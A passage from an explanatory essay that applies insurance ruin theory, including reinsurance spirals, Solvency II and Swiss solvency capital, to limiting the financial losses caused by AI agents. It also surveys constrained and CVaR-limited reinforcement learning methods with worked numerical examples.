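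A spiral can also make the market react very abruptly to a small increase in the original loss. Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the London Market* gives an example in which 200 insurers share the cover for a \$1.2 billion oil rig. Each keeps the first \$1 million of its own loss and reinsures the rest, mostly with the other 199. A hundred outside reinsurers share in only the lowest \$1.5 million of each insurer's reinsurance. Fifty of the insurers have bought \$5 million of reinsurance each, and the other 150 have bought \$10 million each.

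Retentions absorb the first \$200 million of damage and the outsiders absorb the next \$100 million, at which point gross claims total \$600 million. If damage rises by another \$1 million, no outsider is left to take it. It circulates among the insurers until the fifty with the least cover have none left, and gross claims jump to just over \$1.3 billion. Those fifty then bear all further damage up to \$550 million, when each has lost \$6 million instead of the \$1 million it planned for.

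Many underwriters did not know they were in this position. Their contracts often covered another company's whole portfolio, so they could not recognise a risk they had already insured. They also sold the highest layers of cover too cheaply. Outside a spiral, losses rarely reach those layers, so a low price is reasonable. In a spiral, a loss that exceeds the retentions passes into higher and higher layers without shrinking, so claims on the upper layers are almost as likely as claims on the lower ones.

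Reinsurance between distant places can still spread risk. In Bain's example, European reinsurers exchange windstorm risks with Japanese ones, because storms in the two regions are independent. But if the Japanese reinsurers then reinsure the European risks back in Europe, those risks become concentrated again.

Timing caused further trouble at Lloyd's, the London market where groups of investors called syndicates insure risks. Bell notes that Lloyd's required syndicates to pay claims within seven days, while their own recoveries usually took about 28 days. Some syndicates had to borrow, and others ran out of money.

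Piper Alpha was one of several catastrophes between 1987 and 1990. Bain cites an estimate that certain Lloyd's syndicates lost about £3.5 billion on this kind of business from 1989 to 1992. He recommends that every buyer of reinsurance keep a significant share of each claim. If each company kept a fifth, for example, the claims would shrink by a fifth at every step, and one dollar of loss could produce at most five dollars of gross claims.

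### Solvency II: a ruin probability in law

Solvency II, a set of EU rules that has applied to insurers since 2016, limits the chance of ruin directly. It requires each insurer to hold capital equal to its VaR at 99.5% over one year, so the chance that a year's losses use up that capital should be no more than one in 200. Capital here means roughly assets minus liabilities, where liabilities include expected future payments on existing contracts.

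An insurer can calculate the requirement with a standard formula. It first works out a separate capital charge $C_i$ for each type of risk, such as falls in the value of investments or unexpectedly large claims. It then combines them:

$$C = \sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j \rho_{ij}\,C_i C_j}.$$

The correlation matrix contains the numbers $\rho_{ij}$, which express how closely each pair of risks moves together. Each risk has a correlation of 1 with itself. For two risks, the formula becomes

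$$C = \sqrt{C_1^2 + C_2^2 + 2\rho\, C_1C_2}.$$

Suppose that an insurer needs €60 million for investment losses alone and €80 million for storm claims alone:

| Correlation | Capital for both risks | Saving compared with adding the charges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €100 million | €40 million |
| 0.25 | €111.4 million | €28.6 million |
| 1 | €140 million | None |

The 2009 directive that created Solvency II uses 0.25 for investment losses and non-life insurance losses, so this insurer would hold €111.4 million.

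The EU has recently reviewed these rules, and the amended directive will apply from January 30, 2027 (Baldauf, *Solvency II 2020 Review*, 2025). The European Commission published the details in February 2026 in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269*. Ashurst, a law firm, reports revised correlations between different kinds of investment risk. Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) also lists changes to the capital charges for shares and securitised loans. The review keeps the basic standard of 99.5% over one year.

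### Correlation and joint extremes

The square-root formula is exact if losses follow a joint normal distribution with an average of zero, because VaR is then a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and standard deviations combine by the same formula. With other distributions, pairs of losses with the same correlation can have very different chances of being extreme together.

For example, an insurer might have two lines of business whose results vary independently in ordinary years, each with a standard deviation of €10 million around zero. Once in a hundred years, on average, a common cause adds a loss of €58 million to each line. The correlation between their yearly losses is then 0.25. Each line alone has a VaR of €58 million at 99.5%, because its loss exceeds that amount in half of the years when the common cause occurs. With a correlation of 0.25, the standard formula gives €91.7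 million for the two lines together, but their true VaR is €116 million, the same as if the correlation were 1. If the insurer held €91.7 million, its ruin probability would be about 0.96% a year, nearly double the legal limit.

The difference arises because, in this example, when the first line has a one-in-200 loss, the second has an equally extreme loss half of the time. If the losses were jointly normal with the same correlation of 0.25, that would happen only about 3% of the time. For any correlation below 1, the normal figure falls towards zero as the losses become more extreme. The normal distribution therefore has no "tail dependence", the statistical term for the tendency of extremes to coincide.

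The insurer could not learn this from ordinary years' data. A ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing no bad year, and the two lines would then look independent. An insurer that used a correlation of zero would hold even less capital.

Setting every correlation to 1 as a precaution, which means adding the charges, can still understate the total VaR, although it would have given the right answer for the two lines. Suppose an insurer covers one building worth €1 billion against an earthquake with an annual probability of 0.4%. Its VaR at 99.5% is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 0.5%. If the insurer adds a similar building in a distant country, the chance of losing at least one is 0.8%, and the VaR rises to €1 billion, even though the two separate charges still add up to zero.

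### The Swiss alternative

Switzerland, which is not in the EU, avoids this problem by using CVaR. The Swiss Solvency Test requires capital for the average loss over the worst 1% of years. With one building, that 1% includes the 0.4% of years in which the earthquake happens, so the CVaR is €400 million. With two buildings, it is €800 million.

If losses are normally distributed, the Swiss standard is only slightly stricter, because CVaR at 99% is about 3% higher than VaR at 99.5%. If the yearly loss follows the Pareto distribution from the previous section, the Swiss figure is 45% higher, at 19 compared with 13.1. But CVaR requires the insurer to estimate the size of losses in the extreme tail, where it has the fewest observations. CVaR also doesn't protect against a common cause that the insurer has left out of its model.

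### What a one-year horizon leaves out

Both systems use a one-year horizon, but a 0.5% chance of ruin per year becomes a 14% chance over 30 years if the years are independent. The real risk may be higher after a catastrophe, because the insurer has less capital when protection becomes more expensive. In London, prices for reinsuring reinsurers were 1,000% higher in 1991 than in 1988, according to Bell.

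Some claims also take much longer than a year to settle. Bell found evidence that claims from Hurricane Alicia, which struck in 1983, were still circulating in the spiral in November 1989. Solvency II partly addresses this by counting expected future payments as liabilities. If the estimate of those payments rises during the year, capital falls immediately. The capital requirement does not cover bad news that arrives in later years.

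The Swiss test also requires the insurer to hold enough to compensate another company for the cost of the capital it would need to take over the existing contracts after a very bad year, according to Swiss Re's *Methodology and valuation*. Solvency II includes a similar "risk margin" in the liabilities. Both provisions help customers once an insurer is in trouble, but they do not make trouble less likely.

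A year can also be too long if the calculation uses only the values at its start and end, because a cash shortage like the one at Lloyd's can occur in between.

### Stress tests and internal models

An insurer may apply to use an internal model, its own simulation of its risks, instead of the standard formula. For storm damage, the model can follow Clark's method and let one event cause many claims. But the insurer has an incentive to choose assumptions that lower its capital requirement. Under the rules in FINMA (2024), the Swiss supervisor examines internal models and can require extra capital.

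Supervisors also run stress tests, in which insurers calculate their losses in a specified scenario, such as a severe storm during a stock-market crash. Insurers can do this without knowing the scenario's probability or the correlation between its parts. The tests' weakness is the choice of scenario. Churney and Ma observe that some insurers already tested their portfolios against a few severe events in the 1980s, and that a company preparing for particular storms can overlook others that would cost it just as much.

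In a reverse stress test, an insurer starts from ruin and looks for events that could cause it. One of the fifty weaker insurers in Bain's oil-rig market could have asked what would exhaust its \$5 million of reinsurance. Any direct loss above \$1.5 million would have done so if the other insurers had suffered the same loss. To find this out, the insurer would have needed to know who reinsured whom across the market, and Bain thinks that information was practically impossible to get.

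### What an operator of AI agents could copy

The pin map is the easiest of these practices to copy, and it requires no loss data. An operator can list what its agents share, such as a model, a set of instructions, a password or a cloud account. For each item, it can add up the losses that would follow if that item failed everywhere at once, then limit the total to a fraction of its capital, as insurers did after Andrew.

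For the online shop with \$50,000 of capital, a limit of 20% would be \$10,000. The \$60,000 loss from the database accident is far above that, but a working backup would bring the loss within the limit. If someone checked a sample of refunds every day, a misread refund rule would probably go unnoticed for one day instead of seven, which would cut the loss from \$40,000 to about \$5,700.

The shop's owner can also run a stress test by giving the agent a deliberately wrong refund rule on a copy of the database and seeing how much damage it does before anyone stops it. For a reverse stress test, the owner can start from a loss of \$50,000 and ask which combinations of permissions would allow it.

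The London spiral suggests checking who would ultimately fund any promise to pay. If the model's supplier has promised to compensate the shop for the agent's mistakes, the owner should count that promise as capital only if the supplier could pay all its customers at once, because a defect in the model would affect them together.

Clark's method is harder to transfer to AI agents. Clark assumed that the probabilities behind storms stay the same over time, so a hurricane from 1900 was still useful evidence in 1986. A supplier may replace an agent's model within months, and the old model's failures may be poor evidence about the new one. Operators could still simulate failures and estimate the damage they would do under an agent's current permissions, much as Clark applied wind speeds to houses. They can run thousands of trials, which nobody can do with real hurricanes, but those trials can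 miss a common cause that appears only in real use.

The 99.5% annual VaR and the correlation matrix for extreme losses are the hardest parts of Solvency II to copy, because both depend on rare events. An operator would need about 600 years without ruin to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that ruin happens less than once in 200 years. Running 600 agents for a year would provide the same evidence only if they failed independently. If they all used the same model, a year without ruin might show only that nothing had yet triggered a flaw they shared.

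## Reinforcement learning with a limit on expected cost

Insurers keep the chance of ruin low by holding capital and turning down risks. The developer of an AI agent can also build a limit into the agent's training. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, usually over many episodes in a simulator. The standard way to add a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected reward while its expected cumulative cost stays below a limit $d$:

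$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. "Markov" means the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Many versions multiply the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less.

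A developer could instead subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) object that the developer would then not know how likely the trained agent is to cause an accident. They also think the cost of an explosion should not be combined with a chemical plant's yield when lives are at stake.

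Eitan Altman set out the theory in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues published *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which applies the limit to each update of a neural network's policy. In 2019, Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. In *Sauté RL* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues say they believe Ray's team was also the first to combine PPO, a widely used training algorithm, with the Lagrangian method. The result, PPO-Lagrangian, is still a standard baseline.

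### One update of the multiplier

The Lagrangian method puts a price on cost. The agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, where $\lambda$ is called the multiplier. After each batch of episodes, the training program compares the average cost, $\hat J$, with the limit. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library, gives the update as

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(\lambda + \eta(\hat J - d),\; 0\big),$$

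where $\eta$ is a learning rate. The multiplier therefore rises while cost exceeds its limit and falls otherwise, but never below zero.

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another library, has an example with a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. If a batch of episodes costs 50 on average, the new multiplier is

$$0.001 + 0.035\times(50-25) = 0.876 .$$

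Suppose one action in some state brings 1 more reward than the agent's average action, but also 2 more cost. SafePO scores an action by its extra reward minus $\lambda$ times its extra cost, divided by $1+\lambda$. Before the update, this action scored about 1, so training made the agent choose it more often. Its score is now $(1-1.752)/1.876$, or about $-0.4$, so training makes the agent choose it less often. If the average cost then drops to 15, $\lambda$ falls to 0.526 and the action's score rises to about $-0.03$.

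In practice, the first step may be much smaller, because some programs pass the update through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, point out that Adam's first step equals the learning rate, however large the excess, so the multiplier in the example would rise only to 0.036.

The multiplier reacts to costs that the agent has already caused, so it tends to rise too late and then stay high for too long. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the multiplier's update with a control engineering technique that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, which cut violations by up to 74%. According to OmniSafe, a large starting multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement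 Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that results on eight tasks were highly sensitive to the multiplier.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven constrained methods with ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each agent for 500 million steps and set the cost limit at 25 per episode. The table shows some of their results:

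| Method | Treatment of cost | Average cost within the limit | Highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% of cases | 2 of 24 cases |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
| Sauté PPO | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 25% | 1 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably but rarely earned the highest reward. An agent can keep its cost low by doing very little. In a simulated car race, Tetteh and Fleming found that average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance driven, and no agent completed the first of the seven stages.

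PPO-Lagrangian does not always keep cost within the limit. *SteinGate* (2026) found that Lagrangian methods stayed above the limit on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym.

### What an average permits

Suppose that one policy costs exactly 1 in every episode. Another costs nothing in 99.9% of episodes and 1,000 in the remaining 0.1%. Both have an expected cost of 1 per episode, so both satisfy a limit of 1. Over 1,000 episodes, the second policy has a chance of

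$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

of causing at least one loss of 1,000. If the operator has capital of 500, no income, and a horizon of 100 episodes, the first policy is certain to leave 400. The second has a 9.5% chance of ruining the operator.

An average over test episodes can hide the same problem. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in three of those episodes and zero in the others would pass, with an average of 23.4.

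Real training results also show many high-cost episodes. In Tetteh and Fleming's easiest driving simulation, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost limit of 25, but 14% of its test episodes had costs above 100. The average could still have been within the limit. In the hardest simulation, 31.6% of test episodes exceeded 100, which puts the average above 31 and therefore over the limit.

The average can also hide differences between starting conditions. Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a double pendulum, a task in which better performance raises the safety cost. Agents with a limit on average cost learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others. The average was acceptable, but the cost of individual runs varied widely.

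A limit on expected cost gives some protection against ruin. If costs are never negative, then by Markov's inequality the chance of a total cost of $u$ or more is at most the expected cost divided by $u$. The online shop's owner, with \$50,000 of capital, could therefore keep the ruin probability within 0.5% by limiting expected losses to \$250 over the whole horizon. But the shop's agent causes expected losses of \$1,000 a week, so it would reach this limit in less than two days. The inequality holds even for the worst possible pattern of losses, and most patterns are much less dangerous. A limit on CVaR would give more weight to rare, large losses, but a developer can also limit the ruin probability directly.

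### Ruin probability as an expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process can express a ruin limit exactly if the developer changes the state and the cost. The new state adds the surplus $U_t$ to what the agent could already observe. Each step adds income to the surplus and subtracts losses. When the surplus falls below zero, the process enters a "ruined" state that it can never leave. The cost is 1 on entering this state and zero otherwise.

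Let $K$ be the total cost of one run up to the horizon $T$. If ruin happens, $K=1$, because the process can enter the ruined state only once. Otherwise, $K=0$. Therefore

$$E[K] = 1\times P(\text{ruin by }T) + 0\times P(\text{no ruin by }T) = \psi(u,T).$$

The limit $E[K]\le\varepsilon$ is then the same as $\psi(u,T)\le\varepsilon$, so a developer can use any method for limiting expected cost unchanged. Geibel and Wysotzki proved this equivalence for any set of "error states" in a 2005 paper. They applied it to a tank that feeds a distillation column, where an error meant that the liquid's level or concentration left its permitted range.

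The proof requires a discount factor of 1. With the common value of 0.99, ruin at step 500 would add only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066, to the expected cost, so a limit of 0.5% would permit a 76% chance of ruin at that step. The discounted cost is a version of the Gerber–Shiu function. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) avoids this problem in its PPO-Lagrangian baseline by using no discounting and a cost of 0 or 1 at the end of each episode, so the average cost is the share of episodes that fail.

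Including the surplus in the state also allows a better policy. Suppose an agent has to move two databases, and its operator has \$10,000 of capital. A fast method saves the operator \$5,000 each time but has a 10% chance of causing a \$6,000 loss. A slow method saves \$3,000 and is safe. The savings do not count towards the surplus.

| Policy | Expected saving | Ruin probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast both times | \$10,000 | 1% |
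| Fast once, slow once | \$8,000 | 0 |
| Fast first, then slow only if the first move failed | \$9,800 | 0 |

The last policy removes the risk of ruin but lowers expected savings by \$200. Only an agent that knows how much capital is left can follow it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) argues that for a limit on total damage, the remaining budget is all the agent needs to remember about past damage.

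Even an exact limit on ruin probability applies to an average over everything random, including the choice of policy. An operator could meet a 0.5% limit by randomly choosing between two policies, with a 10% chance of using one that has a 5% ruin probability and a 90% chance of using one that never causes ruin. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) test a baseline that draws a policy this way at the start of each run. If the limit must hold whichever policy is drawn, the operator has to apply it to each policy separately.

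### Why ruin is hard to learn from

If the ruin probability is 0.5%, the new cost is zero in 199 of every 200 episodes. Tetteh and Fleming's racing agents train for about 1,000 episodes, in batches of 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes. An agent with a ruin probability of 0.5% would have no ruin in 90% of batches, and only about five ruins in all of its training.

The multiplier would also move very slowly. Suppose the limit is 0.5% but the true ruin probability is 1%. With SafePO's learning rate of 0.035 and the simple update rule, the multiplier would rise by an average of $0.035\times0.005=0.000175$ per batch, so it would need about 5,700 batches to rise by 1. The developer could increase the learning rate, but a single ruin in a batch of 20 episodes would then cause a large jump, even if the policy had not become more dangerous.

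A warning before an accident would help, so Tetteh and Fleming tried to create one with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, such as a car about to hit a barrier. In the racing simulation, none of the CLIP scores rose before collisions. Agents trained with the scores had fewer very costly episodes in the hardest driving simulation (19.4% instead of 31.6%) but more in the easiest one (32.7% instead of 14%).

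Testing a finished policy is difficult for the same reason. If its ruin probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no ruin in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs without ruin | Upper bound on the ruin probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
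| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

A good policy can easily fail a test that allows no ruins. If its true probability of ruin is 0.1% per run, it has only a 55% chance of completing 600 runs without one. A longer test that allows a few ruins is fairer. Five or fewer ruins in about 2,100 runs also show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of ruin is at most 0.5%, and the same policy would pass that test 98% of the time.

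Lu and Yi give a general formula for the number of test runs:

$$M = \frac{2\ln(2m/\zeta)}{\rho^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of separate limits, $\zeta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion, and $\rho$ is a safety margin. Their program accepts a policy if the measured probability plus half the margin is within the limit. With one limit, $\zeta=5\%$ and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives about 3,000 runs. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points, which would suit a limit of 0.5%, it gives about 1.8 million. The formula is valid for any probability, and this makes it wasteful for very small ones.

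All these numbers assume independent runs, which tests that share one written refund rule are not.

### Keeping the budget in view

Sootla and colleagues' method, Sauté RL, aims to keep every run within its budget with probability 1. The agent's state includes its remaining budget, and once the budget is gone, the agent receives a penalty at every step. In theory, the penalty is infinite, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the best policy for the changed problem is then also the best one that never exceeds the budget, if such a policy exists. If a single action can cause an arbitrarily large loss, as with the exponential claims of the classical insurer, the agent can satisfy the limit only by avoiding that action.

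In practice, the penalty has to be finite, so an agent may still accept a small chance of ruin for a large enough gain. In the double-pendulum task, a penalty of 200 worked well, but penalties of 10,000 or more led to more violations, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

Their tests compared five trained policies per method, with 100 runs for each policy. In the pendulum swing-up task, the Sauté agents stayed within the budget, while some runs of the Lagrangian agents exceeded it. This supports the method, although 100 successful runs of a policy cannot rule out a 3% chance of failure per run. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté runs exceeded the budget. Later comparisons were less favourable. In Tomilin and colleagues' tests, Sauté PPO kept even its average cost within the limit in only a quarter of cases, and *SteinGate* also reported frequent violations.

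An operator can change the budget without retraining the agent. Sootla and colleagues trained agents with random budgets between 5 and 100, then tested them successfully at 40 and 80. A shop owner could give such an agent a smaller budget after a bad month.

Some language-model agents already keep track of a budget. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) includes an agent's remaining tool calls and tokens (the units of text a model processes) in its state. A successful tool call always uses one unit of the tool-call budget, so a program can simply stop the agent when no calls are left. But the size of a harm is often unknown until after the action.

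Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, put the cumulative violation in the state but use a milder penalty. Their agent acts indefinitely in an environment with a finite number of states and has to keep its long-run average cost within a limit. They prove that, with high probability, its total violation after $T$ steps grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. The total can still keep growing, and if each unit of violation were a loss, it could eventually exhaust any fixed amount of capital. Apart from logarithmic factors, no learning method can improve on this rate while keeping its reward close to the best possible.

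### Limiting the probability directly

In chance-constrained learning, the limit applies to the probability that a run's total cost is too high:

$$P\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) > d\Big) \le \delta .$$

Without discounting or income, this is a ruin limit with capital $d$. Costs are never negative, so the total cost ends above $d$ if and only if it passed $d$ at some point.

*Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates such limits from simulated runs. It sorts the runs by how close they came to breaking a limit, or how far they exceeded it. For a 1% limit, it checks the run that is worse than 99% of the others. This needs no assumption about the distribution of outcomes, but with only a few hundred runs, the result depends on the worst two or three.

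Lu and Yi's method calculates an upper bound on the probability instead. It first samples what happens after each action in each state. To be cautious, it rounds the starting budget down and each cost up. It then works backwards from the horizon. At the end, the probability of violation, $q$, is 1 if the budget is exhausted and 0 if it is not. At an earlier step $h$, with state $s$ and remaining budget $b$,

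$$q(s,b,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; q(s',b',h+1),$$

where $a$ is the action the policy chooses, $s'$ is a possible next state, and $b'$ is the budget after the step. In the database example with the fast method both times, the chance of ruin is 10% if the first move fails and zero if it succeeds. The chance at the start is therefore $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0=1\%$.

The true probabilities $P$ are unknown, so the method uses the most dangerous ones compatible with the samples. With high probability, the resulting bound holds for every policy the method considers, so a developer can compare policies without collecting new data for each one. The number of samples needed for safety grows with $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the safety margin, so halving the margin requires four times as many samples. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do much better in general.

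The method was tested on a battery in a standard model of a small power grid. The limit was a 15% chance that discounted overloads would exceed 0.3. The baseline used Markov's inequality to meet this limit, so it kept expected discounted overloads below $0.15\times0.3=0.045$.

| | Direct limit on the probability | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per state and action before it returned policies | 1,500 (59 of 60 trials) | More than 10,000 |
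| Best possible return | 4.464 | 4.455 |

With 5,000 samples, the direct method found the best policy in all 60 trials. The difference in return is only 0.2%, so the direct method's main advantage here was needing much less data. However, a limit of 15% is far looser than an insurer's 0.5%. The guarantee also assumes that each action has only a few possible results and that a separate program can solve the planning problem, which may take too long for a large system. Lu and Yi offer a version that learns from whole runs for cases where sampling each state and action is impractical, but it may end without approving any policy.

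*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) uses one controller for the task and another designed to keep the system in a set of safe states. Under a fixed policy, the chance of staying safe for $n$ steps eventually shrinks roughly like $\Lambda^n$, where $\Lambda$ is at most 1. The safety controller is designed to make $\Lambda$ as large as possible. If $\Lambda$ is 0.9999, for example, the chance of leaving the safe set within 10,000 steps is about 63%. If $\Lambda$ is exactly 1, a suitable policy never leaves the set.

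Lin and colleagues trained 100 agents on a grid with 22 safe cells and 100 more on a simplified car task with 169 safe states. The final policies had no chance of entering an unsafe state within 60 decisions. The researchers calculated this probability exactly from a known model, which is stronger evidence than 100 successful test runs. However, the safety controller could switch on a "Shield" mode that blocks dangerous moves. The agents had to learn when to use this mode, but the designers had already made sure that it worked. Similarly, an operator who can reliably block an AI agent from deleting databases has already solved much of the safety problem.

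### After deployment

Training under a cost limit can still be unsafe, because agents often have to exceed the limit before they learn to stay within it. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reduces such violations by changing the safety budget on a schedule during training. Lin and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the policy that their method would reach after unlimited training, without exploration, and not to a policy trained for a finite time. Mistakes in training matter little in a simulator, but a shop could not let an agent learn from accidents on its real database.

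After training, an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agent follows a fixed policy and no longer uses the multiplier. Unless its state includes the remaining budget, it behaves the same after \$40,000 of losses as after none. If the real environment matches the simulator and the developer has tested the policy on enough runs, the operator can expect the average cost or ruin probability to stay near its measured value. Tetteh and Fleming could test their driving agents only on scenarios from the training pool, so their results do not show how the agents would perform on other roads.

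A common cause that is missing from the simulator can make the measured value badly wrong. Suppose that a policy's ruin probability is 0.5% a year in simulation. In real use, there is a 5% chance each year of a hidden fault, such as a misleading refund rule, which raises the ruin probability to 40%. The true figure is then

$$0.95\times0.5\% + 0.05\times40\% \approx 2.5\%,$$

five times the limit. Another million simulated years would only confirm the 0.5%.

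*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating the multiplier after deployment. On its navigation and speed-limit training tasks, the multiplier usually peaked within the first three episodes, though in one environment it took about ten. An agent that makes many small mistakes could therefore become more careful fairly quickly. This would not help against a single ruinous loss, because the multiplier would rise only after the loss.

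An agent that sees its remaining budget can respond to losses before it is ruined, but only if someone has recorded them. If the shop checks its refunds once a month, the agent may act for weeks as if it still had money that it has already lost.

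## Reinforcement learning with a limit on the worst outcomes

The earlier policy that costs 1 in every episode has the same expected cost as the one that rarely costs 1,000, so a limit on expected cost permits both or neither. A limit on CVaR can permit the first and rule out the second, because over the worst 5% of episodes the first costs 1 on average and the second costs 20.

### The formula for CVaR

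In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published the formula that most training methods use. For a loss $Z$ and a level $\alpha$, such as 95%, the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ of outcomes is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(Z-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold $\nu$, or zero if it does not. Raising $\nu$ by a dollar adds a dollar to the first term but also reduces the excess by a dollar whenever the loss is above $\nu$. For a continuous distribution, the two effects balance when the chance of a loss above $\nu$ is $1-\alpha$, so the best threshold is the VaR.

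Suppose that an agent at the online shop causes these losses:

| Loss in a month | Probability |
|---|---|
| \$0 | 90% |
| \$1,000 | 6% |
| \$10,000 | 3% |
| \$60,000 | 1% |

The expected loss is \$960. The VaR at 95% is \$1,000, because losses stay within that amount in 96% of months. With this threshold, the formula gives

$$1{,}000 + \frac{0.03\times 9{,}000 + 0.01\times 59{,}000}{0.05} = 18{,}200 .$$

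Thresholds of \$0 and \$10,000 give higher values of \$19,200 and \$20,000, so the CVaR is \$18,200. If the largest loss were \$600,000 instead of \$60,000, the VaR would still be \$1,000, but the CVaR would rise to \$126,200.

### Coherence

Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, list four conditions that make a risk measure "coherent", a term that Philippe Artzner and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. A loss that is always at least as large as another must have at least as much risk. Adding a fixed amount to a loss must add the same amount to its risk, and doubling the loss must double the risk. The risk of a weighted average of two losses must not exceed the same weighted average of their risks, so diversification never counts as harmful. CVaR meets all four conditions, but VaR fails the last one.

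For example, an owner could keep \$100,000 worth of records in one database, which an agent has a 4% chance of destroying. Or the owner could divide them between two databases, each with an independent 4% chance of destruction.

| | One database | Two databases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 4% | 7.84% |
| Chance of losing everything | 4% | 0.16% |
| VaR at 95% | \$0 | \$50,000 |
| CVaR at 95% | \$80,000 | \$51,600 |

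Dividing the records makes a total loss 25 times less likely, and the CVaR falls. The VaR rises, as it did when the insurer covered a second building, because the chance of losing something is now above 5%.

Ruin probability can also penalise diversification. If the owner has \$60,000 in capital, dividing the records lowers the chance of ruin from 4% to 0.16%. With \$40,000, dividing them raises it from 4% to 7.84%, because losing either half is enough to ruin the shop. In the second case, an owner who cares only about survival should keep the records together, although the customers would probably prefer them divided.

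### Training on the worst runs

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, extended the Lagrangian method to CVaR limits. Their agent minimises one expected cost while the CVaR of a second cost stays below a limit $d$. The training program learns the threshold $\nu$ along with the policy and the multiplier. In each round, it simulates $N$ episodes and makes three changes:

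1. It raises $\nu$ if more than a share $1-\alpha$ of the episodes cost at least $\nu$, and lowers it if fewer did.
2. It adjusts the policy to lower both the ordinary cost and the excess above $\nu$.
3. It updates the multiplier $\lambda$ as before, with the estimated CVaR in place of the average cost.

The threshold $\nu$ changes fastest and the multiplier slowest, so $\nu$ can approach the current policy's VaR before the policy changes much. Chow and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change would improve.

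The limit contributes this term to the policy's gradient:

$$\frac{\lambda}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(Z_j-\nu)^+\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{episode } j).$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of the policy's parameters and $Z_j$ is the cost of episode $j$. The program moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which makes episodes with a large excess less likely. An episode that costs less than $\nu$ contributes nothing, because a small change in its cost would not affect the average of the worst episodes. Such an episode still helps the agent learn to reduce the ordinary cost.

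This means training needs many episodes. At a level of 95%, a batch of 20 episodes contains on average one from the worst 5%. At 99.5%, only about one batch in ten contains any episode from the worst 0.5%. The formula also multiplies each of these episodes by $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 200 at 99.5%, so a single one can change the policy a lot. In one test, Chow and colleagues trained an agent to decide when to buy a good whose price either doubled or halved at each step. They used a level of 95% and 500,000 simulated episodes, of which about 25,000 would be in the worst 5%.

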